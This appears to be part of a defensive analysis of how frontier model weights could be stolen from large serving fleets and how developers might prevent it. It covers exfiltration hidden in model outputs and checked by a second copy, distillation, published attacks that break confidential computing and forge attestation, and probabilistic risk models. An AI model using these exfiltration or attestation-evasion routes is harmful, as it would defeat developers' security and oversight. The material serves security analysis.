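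The 32-fold reduction is less certain than the table might suggest. Brown and colleagues gave an exam to compressed versions of only two small models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which have about 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. They tested compressed models from another family, Pythia, only on how well they predicted text. The exam was MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test on which random guessing would score about 25 per cent. Compressing Qwen2-1.5B from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, which made it about 14 times smaller, lowered its score from 56.5 to 54.9 per cent. When it was 28 times smaller, it scored 48.4 per cent.

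Both results include further training after compression, which a thief would also have to do. This training used only about 0.01 per cent as much data as the model's original training, so it would cost a small fraction of what the developer spent.

The larger model, Qwen2-7B, did much worse. It fell from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent when made about 11 times smaller, and to 65.5 per cent even when made only 5 times smaller. It received a twentieth as much further training as the smaller model, which may explain some of the difference.

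Brown and colleagues nevertheless suggest that larger models may be easier to compress, perhaps by a factor of 160 for Llama-3-70B. They based this on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and did not test whether the compressed model could still do anything useful. A multiple-choice exam is also a limited test of models that people now use for long programming tasks, because a compressed frontier model might still answer questions but have lost the abilities that made it worth stealing.

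Further compression is less of a threat to developers who already serve their models in a compact form. A trillion-parameter model that takes up 1,000 gigabytes has 8 bits per weight, so making it ten times smaller leaves 0.8 bits. That is between the level at which Qwen2-1.5B lost a little of its performance and the level at which it lost a lot. RAND's tenfold allowance therefore seems sensible as a precaution, but nobody has shown that a frontier model would remain useful after that much compression.

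Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of the thief's success assumes the same chance of detection however active the thief is, and that it ignores the computing needed to compress the model on the compromised machines. Both simplifications probably make the attack look easier than it is.

They also tested three defences. One trained a model to resist compression, which raised the cost of compressing it by only 3 to 10 per cent. Another changed the weights at intervals, without affecting the model's answers, and was meant to stop a thief from fitting together parts stolen at different times. An attacker could easily undo these changes for one layer of a model, but recovering a whole model was much harder.

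The third defence was a hidden watermark recording where and when a copy was in use. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second, and it survived a short period of further training, but Brown and colleagues did not test it against someone trying to remove it. A developer with thousands of otherwise identical copies could use the watermark to identify which site or replica stolen weights came from, though it can't prevent the theft.

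### Checking answers with another copy

Rinberg and colleagues propose a way to limit how much stolen data a thief can hide in a model's answers. A language model chooses each token partly at random, using random numbers that the computer generates from a starting value called a seed. A second server running the same model on the same request with the same seed should therefore produce almost exactly the same tokens. Hiding data in an answer changes some of those tokens.

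The match is imperfect because small rounding differences between runs can change the result. In the experiments, this left about 2 per cent of tokens uncertain. A thief who wants to avoid detection must hide data within that variation, which leaves much less room than the full text.

In the threat model, the attacker inside controls everything the serving machine sends back, and an outside accomplice may choose the requests, seeds and settings. But the second server and the logs must be trustworthy, and the attacker must not be able to predict which answers will be checked. Rinberg and colleagues exclude physical theft and side channels, such as sending information through the timing of answers.

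Rinberg and colleagues tested four open-weight models with between 3 billion and 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a thief who stayed within the permitted variation could use less than 0.5 per cent of the output to carry information, so a theft that would otherwise take one day would take more than 200 days. This share is an upper bound for the prompts tested, and they expect the real amount to be much lower.

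The false alarm rate is unclear because the study gives it as below 1 per cent in one place and as 0.01 per cent in another. If the rate applies to each token and the errors are independent, a 1 per cent rate would produce at least one false alarm in 99 per cent of honest 500-token answers, and a 0.01 per cent rate would do so in about 5 per cent. At either rate, a developer would have to look for patterns across many answers, and the study does not settle how to combine the results from different tokens, users and machines.

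Checking answers takes less compute than producing them. The second server can process a finished answer all at once instead of writing it token by token, which is typically three to ten times more efficient. It also needs to check only a sample. If a service sends 500 million messages a day and 1 per cent carry stolen data, a sample of 0.02 per cent of all messages would include, on average, 1,000 of those.

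Combining the two studies gives an estimate of the benefit. Brown and colleagues assumed that a tenth of the text could carry stolen data. If checking reduced that to 0.5 per cent, stealing a compressed model through text alone in their scenario would take 20 times as long, or about ten years instead of 188 days. With the same daily chance of detection, the thief's chance of success would fall from 83 per cent to about 2 per cent. This estimate is rough because the 10 per cent and 0.5 per cent figures don't measure exactly the same thing.

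The checking server needs its own copy of the weights, but if that copy is well protected, adding it could make the whole fleet safer. The server has no customers and doesn't need to be fast, so the developer can isolate it almost completely. It can also run different software, so an exploit for the serving machines wouldn't necessarily work on it. If an attacker could reach it as easily as the other servers, the defence would make theft more likely, in line with the rule that every added server increases risk.

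Checking can reveal a theft but does not by itself stop it. To do that, a developer could withhold and regenerate answers that fail the check, or slow down accounts and machines that produce too many suspicious tokens. Rinberg and colleagues did not test the method with speculative decoding, a common technique for making models answer faster. They also say that a determined attacker might find prompts that make more tokens uncertain, which would leave more room for stolen data.

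### Routes that avoid the limit

A limit on network traffic does not stop a thief from carrying the weights out on an unencrypted drive, much as OpenAI's staff carried o3 into Los Alamos. Each additional site has its own drives and technicians, so the number of sites still matters for physical theft even when the network is perfectly controlled.

Insiders may be able to bypass or change the limit. Anthropic's 2025 security standard does not aim to stop what it calls sophisticated insiders, defined as people who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. These people are the best placed to steal the weights. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical essay about the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, argues that corporate espionage teams could take Claude's weights without much difficulty, though at great business risk. It is particularly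 concerned about the cloud companies that host the model. Anthropic's standard requires these partners to have equivalent security, including protection against insiders, but a partner's staff would be on their own company's side of any output limit.

Stored copies create another gap in the output limit. A developer that releases a new model has to send the full weights from central storage to every site. This would take years under the limit, so the connection that carries them needs an exemption. At 10 gigabits a second, that connection can send 1 terabyte in about 13 minutes, and an attacker who can redirect it doesn't have to hide anything in customers' answers. The limit also doesn't cover backups outside the protected network.

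Someone can also imitate a model without taking its weights or breaking into any server, by collecting its answers and training another model on them, which is called distillation. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* counts a distillation attack as successful if it uses about 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement on tests of high-risk abilities. If each transcript is 100 kilobytes, 10,000 of them come to 1 gigabyte, a thousandth of the size of a 1-terabyte model. An output limit loose enough for ordinary customers would let that through, and comparing the answers with a second copy's would find nothing wrong, because they are genuine.

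Brown and colleagues say that models trained on another model's answers typically perform significantly worse than the original, though they also cite research in which people recovered a model's exact final layer just by sending it requests. Someone who steals the weights gets everything the model can do, including anything an imitator would not have learned from its answers.

Developers defend against imitation by changing what customers can see. Anthropic summarises its models' reasoning and, for Fable 5, has a smaller model rewrite much of the text it produces between tool uses. The company trained other models on the resulting transcripts to measure the effect. Those models gained clearly less ability in programming and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

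Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to rise as it closes other ways of obtaining a model's abilities, including distillation. A rival that can no longer learn enough from the model's answers has more reason to pay for a break-in. The size of the weights protects them only if every route out is slow or closed.

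## The view that a copy can be made useless to a thief

Keeping few copies and limiting outgoing data make sense if a copy of the weights works for whoever holds it. Some designs are meant to make a stolen copy useless. A developer can encrypt the weights and give the key only to approved hardware, so that nobody can read a copied file anywhere else. It can also divide the weights so that no single server holds enough of them to run the model. If either design worked perfectly, adding copies would not make theft more likely.

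### How a key reaches an approved machine

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but a computer has to decrypt them to use them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) points out that on a normal server, the host's operating system or hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) could then read the decrypted weights.

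Confidential computing uses hardware to keep data encrypted in memory and shield it from the machine's operator. Intel's version for servers is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Both create confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts with keys the host never has. Nvidia extends the protection to its GPUs.

The developer first encrypts the weights with a random key and sends only the encrypted files to the site. The key stays in a separate key service. A server at the site then starts a confidential virtual machine, and the server's processor records a measurement, a digital fingerprint of the software loaded at launch.

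The virtual machine now has to prove which code and configuration it is running. It does so by attestation, a proof signed by the hardware. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes the sequence for a server with GPUs. Nvidia's software produces a signed report that the GPUs are genuine and in confidential mode. The server places this report in a data field of Intel's attestation, and the processor signs the two together.

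The Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that the confidential computing company OPAQUE released in September 2026, specifies how the key service should respond. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, explains that the service first issues a single-use challenge, which the attestation must include so that nobody can reuse an old attestation. The service checks the signatures, traces the certificates back to the manufacturers and checks that they have not been revoked. If anything fails to meet the developer's conditions, the service withholds the key. Otherwise it encrypts the key so that only that virtual machine can decrypt it. The virtual machine then decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and sends them to the GPUs over an encrypted connection.

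Encryption helps most with stored copies. In the earlier example, a forgotten backup with a 20 per cent chance of theft raised the total risk from 1 per cent to 20.8 per cent. If the backup is encrypted and the thief has, say, a 1 per cent chance of also getting the key, the total risk is 1 − (0.99 × 0.998), or 1.2 per cent.

A running replica gains less because it has to hold the decrypted weights. Attestation shows which software is running but does not show that the software is free of flaws. An attacker who exploits a bug in the serving program is inside the protected virtual machine and can read the weights with the program's permissions. Confidential computing therefore does not change that part of c, the risk shared by every replica.

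### What OPAQUE has demonstrated

OPAQUE presents its standard as protection for developers whose customers insist on running a model on their own infrastructure. Its chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, told Pogorelec that the standard "protects the model from the customer". A developer can also withdraw access later, but this does not protect weights that someone has already decrypted and copied.

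The public demonstration doesn't test this protection. It runs the key service and the workload in one ordinary Python program, with synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 accompanying tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on GPUs. Passing them shows that the program follows the standard's rules, but doesn't show that a particular server can keep weights secret.

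OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. These runs are better evidence that the steps work on real chips, but a successful exchange between uncompromised machines shows little about what a thief could do. Pogorelec notes that a valid signature looks the same whether the key is still in the chip or an attacker has extracted it.

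A server on an isolated network, such as the one at Los Alamos, can't contact a key service outside it. The key service would have to be on the customer's network too, under the physical control of the people it is meant to restrict.

### What current accelerators protect

Nvidia introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 encrypts traffic between the host and the GPU but not the GPU's own memory or NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. This matters for large models because one replica needs many GPUs. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) describes Hopper's solution as assigning a whole group of connected GPUs to one customer and treating the connections between them as private.

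The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts NVLink, but published descriptions disagree about whether it also encrypts the GPU's memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* says it does, while Jain and colleagues say both generations only control access to the memory and leave the weights there unencrypted. The difference matters mainly to an attacker who can open the chip's package, which contains the memory. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's system, says Nvidia's threat model excludes such attacks.

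On servers with Blackwell B300 GPUs, one customer can have a protected group of up to eight GPUs. In the earlier estimate, eight accelerators with 288 gigabytes each were enough for a 1-terabyte model, but a 4-terabyte model needed 32. According to Jain and colleagues, the largest protected group covers a full rack, in Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 system. The protection doesn't cover traffic between racks, and a single server without confidential computing breaks it.

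*The Serialized Bridge* reports that attestation on the B300 can't yet cover the software that controls the switches between GPUs, its settings or the routes it sets up. The host still runs this software, so a key service could approve a server without verifying exactly how its GPUs are connected.

Adoption of confidential computing is at an early stage, and Jain and colleagues say that most inference still runs without it. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked it as the fourth-highest priority in AI security, and the same paper reports that Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to use it for serving models.

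### The cost in speed

If confidential computing slowed the replicas, the developer would need more of them to serve the same users, which would undermine the purpose. Asad and Grunseid measured the slowdown by running the same models with and without confidential computing on the same server, which had eight Nvidia B200 GPUs.

| Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| One GPU, well configured | Under 1% |
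| Large model on four GPUs, well configured | About 1.5% |
| Large model on eight GPUs, well configured | About 3% |
| Standard serving software or unfavourable workloads | 30–40% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

Much of the avoidable slowdown comes from how the host sends work to the GPU. Each command to start a calculation took 3.45 microseconds normally but 15.7 with confidential computing, because the host then has to encrypt it. In a test program that sent about 181 such commands for each token, the time per token rose from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds. When the program recorded the whole sequence once and replayed it with a single command, the time per token rose only from 2,500 to 2,589 microseconds.

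The rest comes mostly from encrypted traffic between GPUs, which explains why eight GPUs lost more speed than four. Loading weights is slower too. The encrypted connection to each GPU carried about 10 gigabytes a second, so loading a 1-terabyte model onto eight GPUs would take at least 12.5 seconds. That delay is minor even for a fleet that starts and stops replicas with demand, but Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how long it takes to complete attestation or start a confidential virtual machine.

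The fleet of 12,500 replicas in the earlier estimate would need about 390 more to make up for a 3 per cent slowdown, and about 6,700 more to make up for a 35 per cent slowdown. Asad and Grunseid compared runs on one machine, which is a sound method, but they work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in a low figure. They didn't test whether the protection resists attack.

### Breaking the protection for under $1,000

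Researchers published several attacks on confidential computing in 2025 and 2026. The cheapest use an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module. SGX, which appears in the table, is an older Intel technology that protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine.

| Attack | Published | What the attacker needs | Hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
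| Battering RAM | October 2025 | Physical access and a $50 interposer | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with older DDR4 memory | Corrupts or replays encrypted memory |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Physical access and equipment costing under $1,000 | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Extracts secret keys, including those behind Intel's attestation |
| Root secret extraction | May 2026 | Software only | First-generation AMD SEV-SNP | Extracts the secret behind AMD's attestation |
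| Mior | September 2026 | Control of the host's software | AMD SEV-SNP | Reads and changes memory, or forges attestation |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Control of the host's software, brief physical access and an interposer costing under $200 | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Reads memory and fakes the launch measurement on TDX |

The Hacker News (2025) described Battering RAM, an attack that redirects memory addresses with the flip of a switch. It doesn't work on the DDR5 memory in newer servers. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by only observing memory traffic. Intel's memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled value, so an attacker can build a dictionary that matches scrambled values to the original data. By observing the traffic while a processor signed something, Chuang and colleagues recovered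 the secret key it was using.

DDRop works because server processors can check that data in memory is encrypted, but not that it is the latest version. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the interposer makes the memory module discard a write, so the processor reads the old value as if it were current. The researchers used this on an up-to-date Intel TDX system to read a virtual machine's private memory and to replace its launch measurement so that an attacker's machine could pass as an approved one.

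The software attacks are more worrying for a developer with many sites, because nobody has to enter a datacentre. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious host can redirect the security processor's reads and writes while that processor sets up AMD's protections. The setup appears to succeed but leaves important protections off. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting the root attestation secret from AMD's first SEV-SNP processors, which undermines a feature meant to prove that a chip has the latest security updates.

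None of these attacks had to break an Nvidia GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* identifies the confidential virtual machine on the CPU as a critical part of the system because it holds the sensitive data before the GPU receives it and has full power to configure the GPU. Chuang and colleagues also took a genuine Nvidia attestation from one computer and presented it as the attestation of another computer that had no protection. They could do this because they could forge the Intel signature that was supposed to tie the two reports together.

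AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation for TEE.fail because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's scope, and Intel (2025) took the same position. Confidential computing can therefore protect weights from a cloud company's software and remote administrators, but a developer still has to trust the technicians who can open the server. At SL4, where third parties must never have access to the weights, it would be hard to accept a partner's datacentre based on attestation alone.

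### One key service, one chip, every copy

A stolen attestation key weakens the protection everywhere. If the key service accepts any genuine, up-to-date Intel processor, a thief can buy one, extract its attestation key at home and sign a false statement that it is running an approved virtual machine. The key service then sends the thief the key that decrypts the weights. The thief still needs the encrypted files, but these may be at any of the developer's sites or in any of its backups.

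Chuang and colleagues describe a defence in which the service accepts only listed processors that are known to be in secure buildings. A thief then has to attack a listed processor, which requires access to a site belonging to the developer or one of its partners. In the earlier formula, the list moves a risk from c, which all copies share, to q, the separate risk of each copy.

An attacker could also let a client check a genuine machine but divert its connection to a compromised one. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research on this attack against attested TLS, a protocol for connecting securely to a protected machine. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the proof of identity to the connection, and none prevented the attack. A key service might avoid the problem by encrypting the key for the approved virtual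 machine itself, as OPAQUE's standard requires.

All copies also share the key service. Someone who controls it can unlock every encrypted copy, however many sites there are, and no replica can start while it is down. Running several instances of the service would fix the outage problem but would put the key in more places.

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the danger of a shared key on Secret, a blockchain network that keeps its users' data private. Every validating computer held the same master key inside protected hardware, and the researchers obtained it by attacking a single computer. *Tessera* (2026), a design for small devices rather than datacentres, has a similar weakness. It encrypts a model with one key, then locks that key separately for each device's chip. A file that unlocks the model on one device is useless on another, but a thief who extracts the model's key from any device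 can decrypt the weights on all of them.

If each site used a different key, a key stolen from one site would not open files taken from another. A thief who had the key and the files from the same site could still open them.

Keys are also very small. *Tessera* uses 256-bit keys, or 32 bytes, which would pass through RAND's limit of 400 kilobytes an hour in less than a third of a second. A developer therefore still has to limit the movement of encrypted files, because an unreadable file becomes a full copy as soon as somebody obtains the key.

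Extending the earlier formula shows what binding weights to hardware could achieve. As before, the attacker has a 1 per cent chance of exploiting a shared flaw in the serving software and a 0.01 per cent chance of gaining other access to any particular replica. Under the table's assumptions, this other access is enough to take unprotected weights, but taking protected weights also requires a way around the chip or the key service. There is a 5 per cent chance that the attacker has such a method, which would work on every replica.

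| Replicas | Chance of theft, unprotected | Chance of theft, bound to hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0110 | 0.0100 |
| 1,000 | 0.104 | 0.015 |
| 12,500 | 0.716 | 0.045 |

With protection, the risk can't exceed 0.01 + (0.99 × 0.05) = 0.0595, however many replicas there are. The risk then depends much less on the number of copies and much more on the reliability of one kind of chip and one key service. The risks in the table would be higher after a year like 2026, when researchers kept finding ways around the chips. If the 0.05 were 0.5, the risk for 12,500 replicas would be 0.36.

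### Scrambling the weights in GPU memory

CloakLM, Jain and colleagues' system, takes a cheaper approach that needs no special hardware. It stores the weights in a confusing order instead of encrypting them. Serving software normally places each layer of a model in one continuous stretch of GPU memory, in the order the model uses it, so someone who copies the raw memory can work out where each part belongs.

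CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters each one over separate 2-megabyte blocks. The serving software keeps a map, so the model runs as before, but a thief who reads the memory from outside doesn't have the map. CloakLM also fills the connection between host and GPU with dummy traffic to slow down anyone copying memory over it.

Jain and colleagues tested the method on models with up to 30 billion parameters. With the normal layout, they could rebuild 11 gigabytes of a model from copied memory in about eight hours. With CloakLM, they couldn't rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time. That amount fills only 32 blocks, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ different orders. The dummy traffic raised the time to copy out 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than 8 minutes.

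They also simulated Hermes, the earlier attack that listens to traffic between host and GPU. Shuffling the layers reduced the accuracy of the rebuilt network from about 90 per cent to 50 per cent, no better than guessing. The network was a small image classifier, not a language model, and the researchers replayed recorded traffic instead of attaching a listening device.

The scrambling had no measurable effect on the speed of answers. Starting a replica took 9 seconds longer for a model with 8 billion parameters and 35.5 seconds longer for one with 30 billion. At the same rate, a trillion-parameter model would need about 20 extra minutes, unless its many GPUs could split the work.

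Jain and colleagues describe the aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy". They assume that the host's operating system and serving software are secure, because anyone who controls those can read the map. The tests used attacks designed for the normal layout. Every number in the model is still in memory, so a thief who knew about CloakLM might look for statistical patterns that show which blocks belong together. The thief would have to work out the order of only one replica, even though each replica has its own random order.

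### A module built only for weights

A secure weight module would go much further than confidential computing on ordinary chips. RAND proposed tamper-proof modules for SL5, and Gekker and colleagues describe how one might work. The module would be a sealed device that stores the weights and does all the calculations. It would have no operating system, hypervisor or drivers for an attacker to exploit, and the outside world could only send it requests and receive answers.

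The module would store the weights in memory that it could write only once. Fixed connections would let the processor use the weights but never copy them to the area that holds inputs and answers. If someone tried to open the case, the module would erase its secrets.

A simpler device would remove many of the software flaws that replicas now share. Gekker and colleagues say that even the best current confidential computing depends on dozens of components, any one of which could expose the weights. A simpler device might also let engineers prove mathematically that it has certain security properties, which is probably impractical for a general-purpose GPU.

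The complete module is probably several years from production. Leading firms estimate that protection against tampering by the most capable states would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and the designers also have to fit the equivalent of a full GPU inside the sealed case. Gekker and colleagues suggest aiming for a slowdown of less than 10 per cent. They leave open who should hold the keys, a choice that would have the same consequences as the choice of key service does today.

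Thousands of identical modules could also share a design flaw. A thief might not need a flaw if they could steal a whole module and make it answer requests, so each module should probably refuse to start without the developer's permission. Neither the module nor the permission requirement would stop someone from training an imitation on the module's answers.

### Splitting the weights between servers

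In the early 1990s, Trouessin, Deswarte and colleagues wrote in *Improvement of Data Processing Security by Means of Fault Tolerance* that copying a computation onto more machines creates more points from which someone could reach confidential information. They proposed giving each machine only a fragment.

*Intrusion-Resilient Middleware Design and Validation*, by Verissimo, Correia and colleagues, describes a technique for storing files called fragmentation-redundancy-scattering. The system cuts a file into fragments, encrypts them and spreads them over several servers. It stores each fragment on more than one server, so the file survives if one fails, but no single server has enough fragments to rebuild the file.

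Trouessin and colleagues compared six ways of processing confidential data reliably. This table gives their ratings for secrecy and for two of the costs.

| Design | Secrecy | Number of processors | Number of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies in one protected area | Unfavourable | Very favourable | Neutral |
| Copies with protection on each machine | Unfavourable | Very favourable | Neutral |
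| Copies that compute on encrypted data | Unfavourable | Favourable | Neutral |
| Copies that decrypt inside a sealed box | Unfavourable | Favourable | Neutral |
| Scattered fragments, each copied | Very favourable | Very unfavourable | Very unfavourable |
| Scattered fragments with secret sharing | Favourable | Neutral | Neutral |

The sealed box closely resembles confidential computing. Trouessin and colleagues already worried that an attacker might swap in a fake box and that its keys would be hard to manage. But they call their ratings subjective, and they were comparing other methods with one they had helped to develop, so their table is more useful as a list of trade-offs than as evidence that fragmentation is the best method.

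Plain fragments are also risky for model weights. If three servers each hold a third of a model, a thief who breaks into one gets a third of the weights, and RAND warns that a quarter might be enough in some designs.

Secret sharing splits a secret into parts that are each meaningless without the others. To share the number 7 between three servers, the developer could choose 5 and 9 at random and then choose 3, so that the three add up to 17, whose last digit is 7. Any two of the parts reveal nothing about the secret, because the missing one could be any digit. In a threshold scheme, the developer can choose how many parts are enough to rebuild the secret, such as any two out of three.

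If a thief needs all k parts, the chance of theft is c + (1 − c)qᵏ. The term q is the chance of stealing any one part by a method that doesn't help with the others, and c is again the chance of a shared flaw that exposes them all. With c = 0.01 and q = 0.1, the risk is 0.01 + (0.99 × 0.1) = 0.109 for a whole copy and 0.01 + (0.99 × 0.001) = 0.011 for a copy split into three parts. A fourth part would hardly help, because almost all the remaining risk comes from c.

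Splitting the model also makes it easier to lose, since the developer needs all the parts too. The next table uses an assumed 1 per cent chance that any one server loses its data, independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Servers | Chance of theft | Chance of losing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One whole copy | 1 | 0.109 | 0.01 |
| Two whole copies | 2 | 0.198 | 0.0001 |
| Three parts, all needed | 3 | 0.011 | 0.03 |
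| Three parts, two copies of each | 6 | 0.017 | 0.0003 |
| Three parts, any two enough | 3 | 0.038 | 0.0003 |

The last two arrangements reduce both risks compared with a single copy, which no number of whole copies can do.

The advantage shrinks if a thief can collect parts over several years. If the thief has a 10 per cent chance per year of getting any particular part, the chance of getting it within five years is 41 per cent, and the chance of getting all three is 7 per cent. The developer can prevent this by regularly replacing the parts with new ones that encode the same weights but don't fit together with the old ones.

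### Why a model on many chips is not split in this sense

Running a replica on 16 accelerators does not give it this protection. A thief who reads one chip gets only a sixteenth of the weights, but one program loads all 16 parts from one stored copy, and the same administrators control every chip. A thief who takes over that program gets all the weights at once.

Multiplying q by itself is valid only if stealing one part doesn't make it easier to steal the next. If a thief who has one of three parts has a 90 per cent chance of getting each of the others, the probability of stealing all three is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081. The total risk is then 0.09, not much lower than the 0.109 for a whole copy.

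To gain real protection, a developer would have to give the parts to separate operators, for example by running the first half of a model's layers in one company's datacentre and the second half in another's. Each token would have to pass through both. The 80-millisecond round trip between Oregon and London would alone limit an answer to about 12 tokens a second, although two datacentres in the same city would avoid most of this delay. Each operator would still hold half the weights in readable form, and might be able to train a replacement for the rest.

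### Computing on parts that nobody can read

Secret sharing could in principle keep every operator from reading any of the weights, even while the model runs. Servers can add shared numbers by each adding the parts it holds, but to multiply them they have to exchange messages, because the result depends on combinations of one server's parts with another's. Trouessin and colleagues warned that multiplication quickly becomes resource-intensive and that comparing two shared numbers works only in some schemes. A language model needs an enormous number of multiplications and many comparisons.

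The servers also can't save time by revealing the results after each layer, because anyone who saw enough of a layer's inputs and outputs could work out its weights.

Splitting a frontier model among three operators in this way would at least triple the hardware, because each part is as large as the original weights and each operator would need enough accelerators for a full replica. We can roughly estimate the delay if we assume that the model has 100 layers and each layer requires 10 exchanges of messages, so that every token needs 1,000 exchanges. With operators in Oregon and London, at 40 milliseconds per exchange, each token would take 40 seconds and a 500-token answer more than five hours. In neighbouring datacentres, at half a millisecond per exchange, the same answer would take about four minutes.

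These times include only network delay, and ten exchanges per layer is probably too few. The operators could process many requests together, so the fleet's total output would fall by less than the speed of each answer. Even so, the method looks far too slow for a public chatbot.

For stored copies, however, secret sharing adds almost no overhead, because nobody has to compute with a backup. The developer can encrypt the weights and split only the key. Verissimo and colleagues describe a storage system that does this for files, using a threshold scheme to protect the key. Only approved users can get enough pieces from the servers to unlock a file, and a few dishonest servers can't unlock it by themselves.

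A developer could do the same with the 32-byte key to its backups, giving one part to each of three separately managed sites and requiring any two parts to rebuild the key. It could then lose a site without losing the model, and a thief would have to break into two sites as well as steal a backup. This would also ease the conflict in RAND's SL5 rule against recovering lost keys, because the developer wouldn't need a separate recovery system.

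## An attack graph for a fleet serving one model

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published an attack graph of a fleet that serves a frontier model. The closest work focuses on the kinds of attack such systems face rather than the number of copies they hold. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) extends MulVAL, a program that builds attack graphs from logical rules, to cover attacks on machine-learning systems, such as tampering with training data. The attack trees in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* include an attacker who breaks into a server to learn a model's parameters.

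The graph in this section is an illustration with assumed probabilities, because developers don't publish such figures and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed thefts from which to calculate a rate. It can still show which disagreements about copies depend on the numbers.

### Three kinds of route

The example developer serves one model from four sites with 250 replicas each. Central storage holds the finished weights and sends them to every site. Twenty employees can make copies, which is the most RAND allows at SL3.

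An outsider can try to reach the weights in three ways:

- through a serving machine, by sending a malicious request past a site's gateway and taking control of a replica
- through central storage, by breaking into the system that distributes the weights
- through staff, by deceiving, bribing or threatening an employee who can make copies

The graph has no arrows between replicas, because a thief who can read one full copy doesn't need another. The table applies the 2017 metrics to this fleet and to a single replica, assuming that the serving software has one flaw, which the attacker exploits with probability 0.01.

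| Measure | One replica | 1,000 replicas |
|---|---|---|
| Paths through serving machines | 1 | 1,000 |
| Paths through storage and staff | 21 | 21 |
| Entry points | 22 | 25 |
| Exploitable vulnerabilities in serving software | 1 | 1,000 |
| Success through serving machines, each path a separate chance | 0.01 | Over 0.999 |
| Success through serving machines, one shared exploit | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The number of paths through serving machines grows a thousandfold, but the risk doesn't change if all of them depend on the same exploit. The number of entry points rises only from 22 to 25, because each new site adds one gateway no matter how many replicas are behind it.

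Path counts can rise when security improves. Suppose the developer requires two of the 20 employees to approve every copy. The attacker then has 190 possible pairs to corrupt instead of 20 individuals. If each employee independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of being corrupted, the annual chance of theft through staff still falls from about 2 per cent to about 0.02 per cent.

Real tools have the same problem. Datadog's *KubeHound* (2023) finds attack paths in Kubernetes, which runs programs in containers across a cluster of machines. A test cluster with 85 machines and 1,982 containers had 66,984 paths to full control. When Datadog merged containers with the same name, which are usually copies of one program, 771 paths remained. Only 20 paths began at a service exposed to the outside. In a separate calculation, blocking one attack technique closed 16 of 18 paths from public services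 but only about 13 per cent of all paths, so the change in the total was a poor measure of how much the fix helped.

### Counting by site

A more useful calculation applies the earlier formula for shared and separate risks to sites instead of replicas. Let g be the yearly chance of theft by a central route, meaning any route whose risk doesn't depend on the number of sites. The assumed value of g is 0.02, with roughly 0.01 from a flaw shared by all the serving software, 0.005 from storage and 0.005 from staff. Let s be the chance of theft through a particular site, for instance by a local technician or through a mistake in the site's configuration. The assumed value of s is 0.005.

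With n sites, the chance of theft is 1 − (1 − g)(1 − s)ⁿ. That gives 0.025 for one site, 0.039 for four and 0.068 for ten. (Simply adding the inputs for four sites would give 0.040, which counts twice the cases where two routes both work.)

One poorly secured site can add more risk than several well-secured ones. If one of the four sites has a risk of 0.05 instead of 0.005, the total risk is 0.083, which is higher than it would be with six more well-secured sites. Jain and colleagues say that serving has to spread over rented accelerators, shared datacentres and distant locations, which is a reason to expect such differences between sites.

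The calculation assumes that a site's risk is the same whether it has 250 replicas or 500. Someone who thinks every server adds risk would instead give each replica its own small risk. A risk of 1 in 50,000 per replica produces almost exactly the same total for the original fleet, but the two methods give different results as the fleet grows.

| Fleet | Risk belongs to the site | Risk belongs to the replica |
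|---|---|---|
| Four sites, 1,000 replicas | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| Four sites, 2,000 replicas | 0.039 | 0.059 |
| Ten sites, 1,000 replicas | 0.068 | 0.039 |
| Ten sites, 2,500 replicas | 0.068 | 0.068 |

The better method depends on what goes wrong. Guards, administrators and network settings usually serve a whole site. *InferD* (2026), a paper on decoy AI servers, notes that serving software often assumes a trusted network and leaves the operator to provide one. Ray, a program for running work across a cluster, has a control panel that by design requires no password, because its makers expect a firewall around it. If a site relied on such software, one mistake in the firewall could expose all 250 replicas at once, so the risk would apply to the site as a whole.

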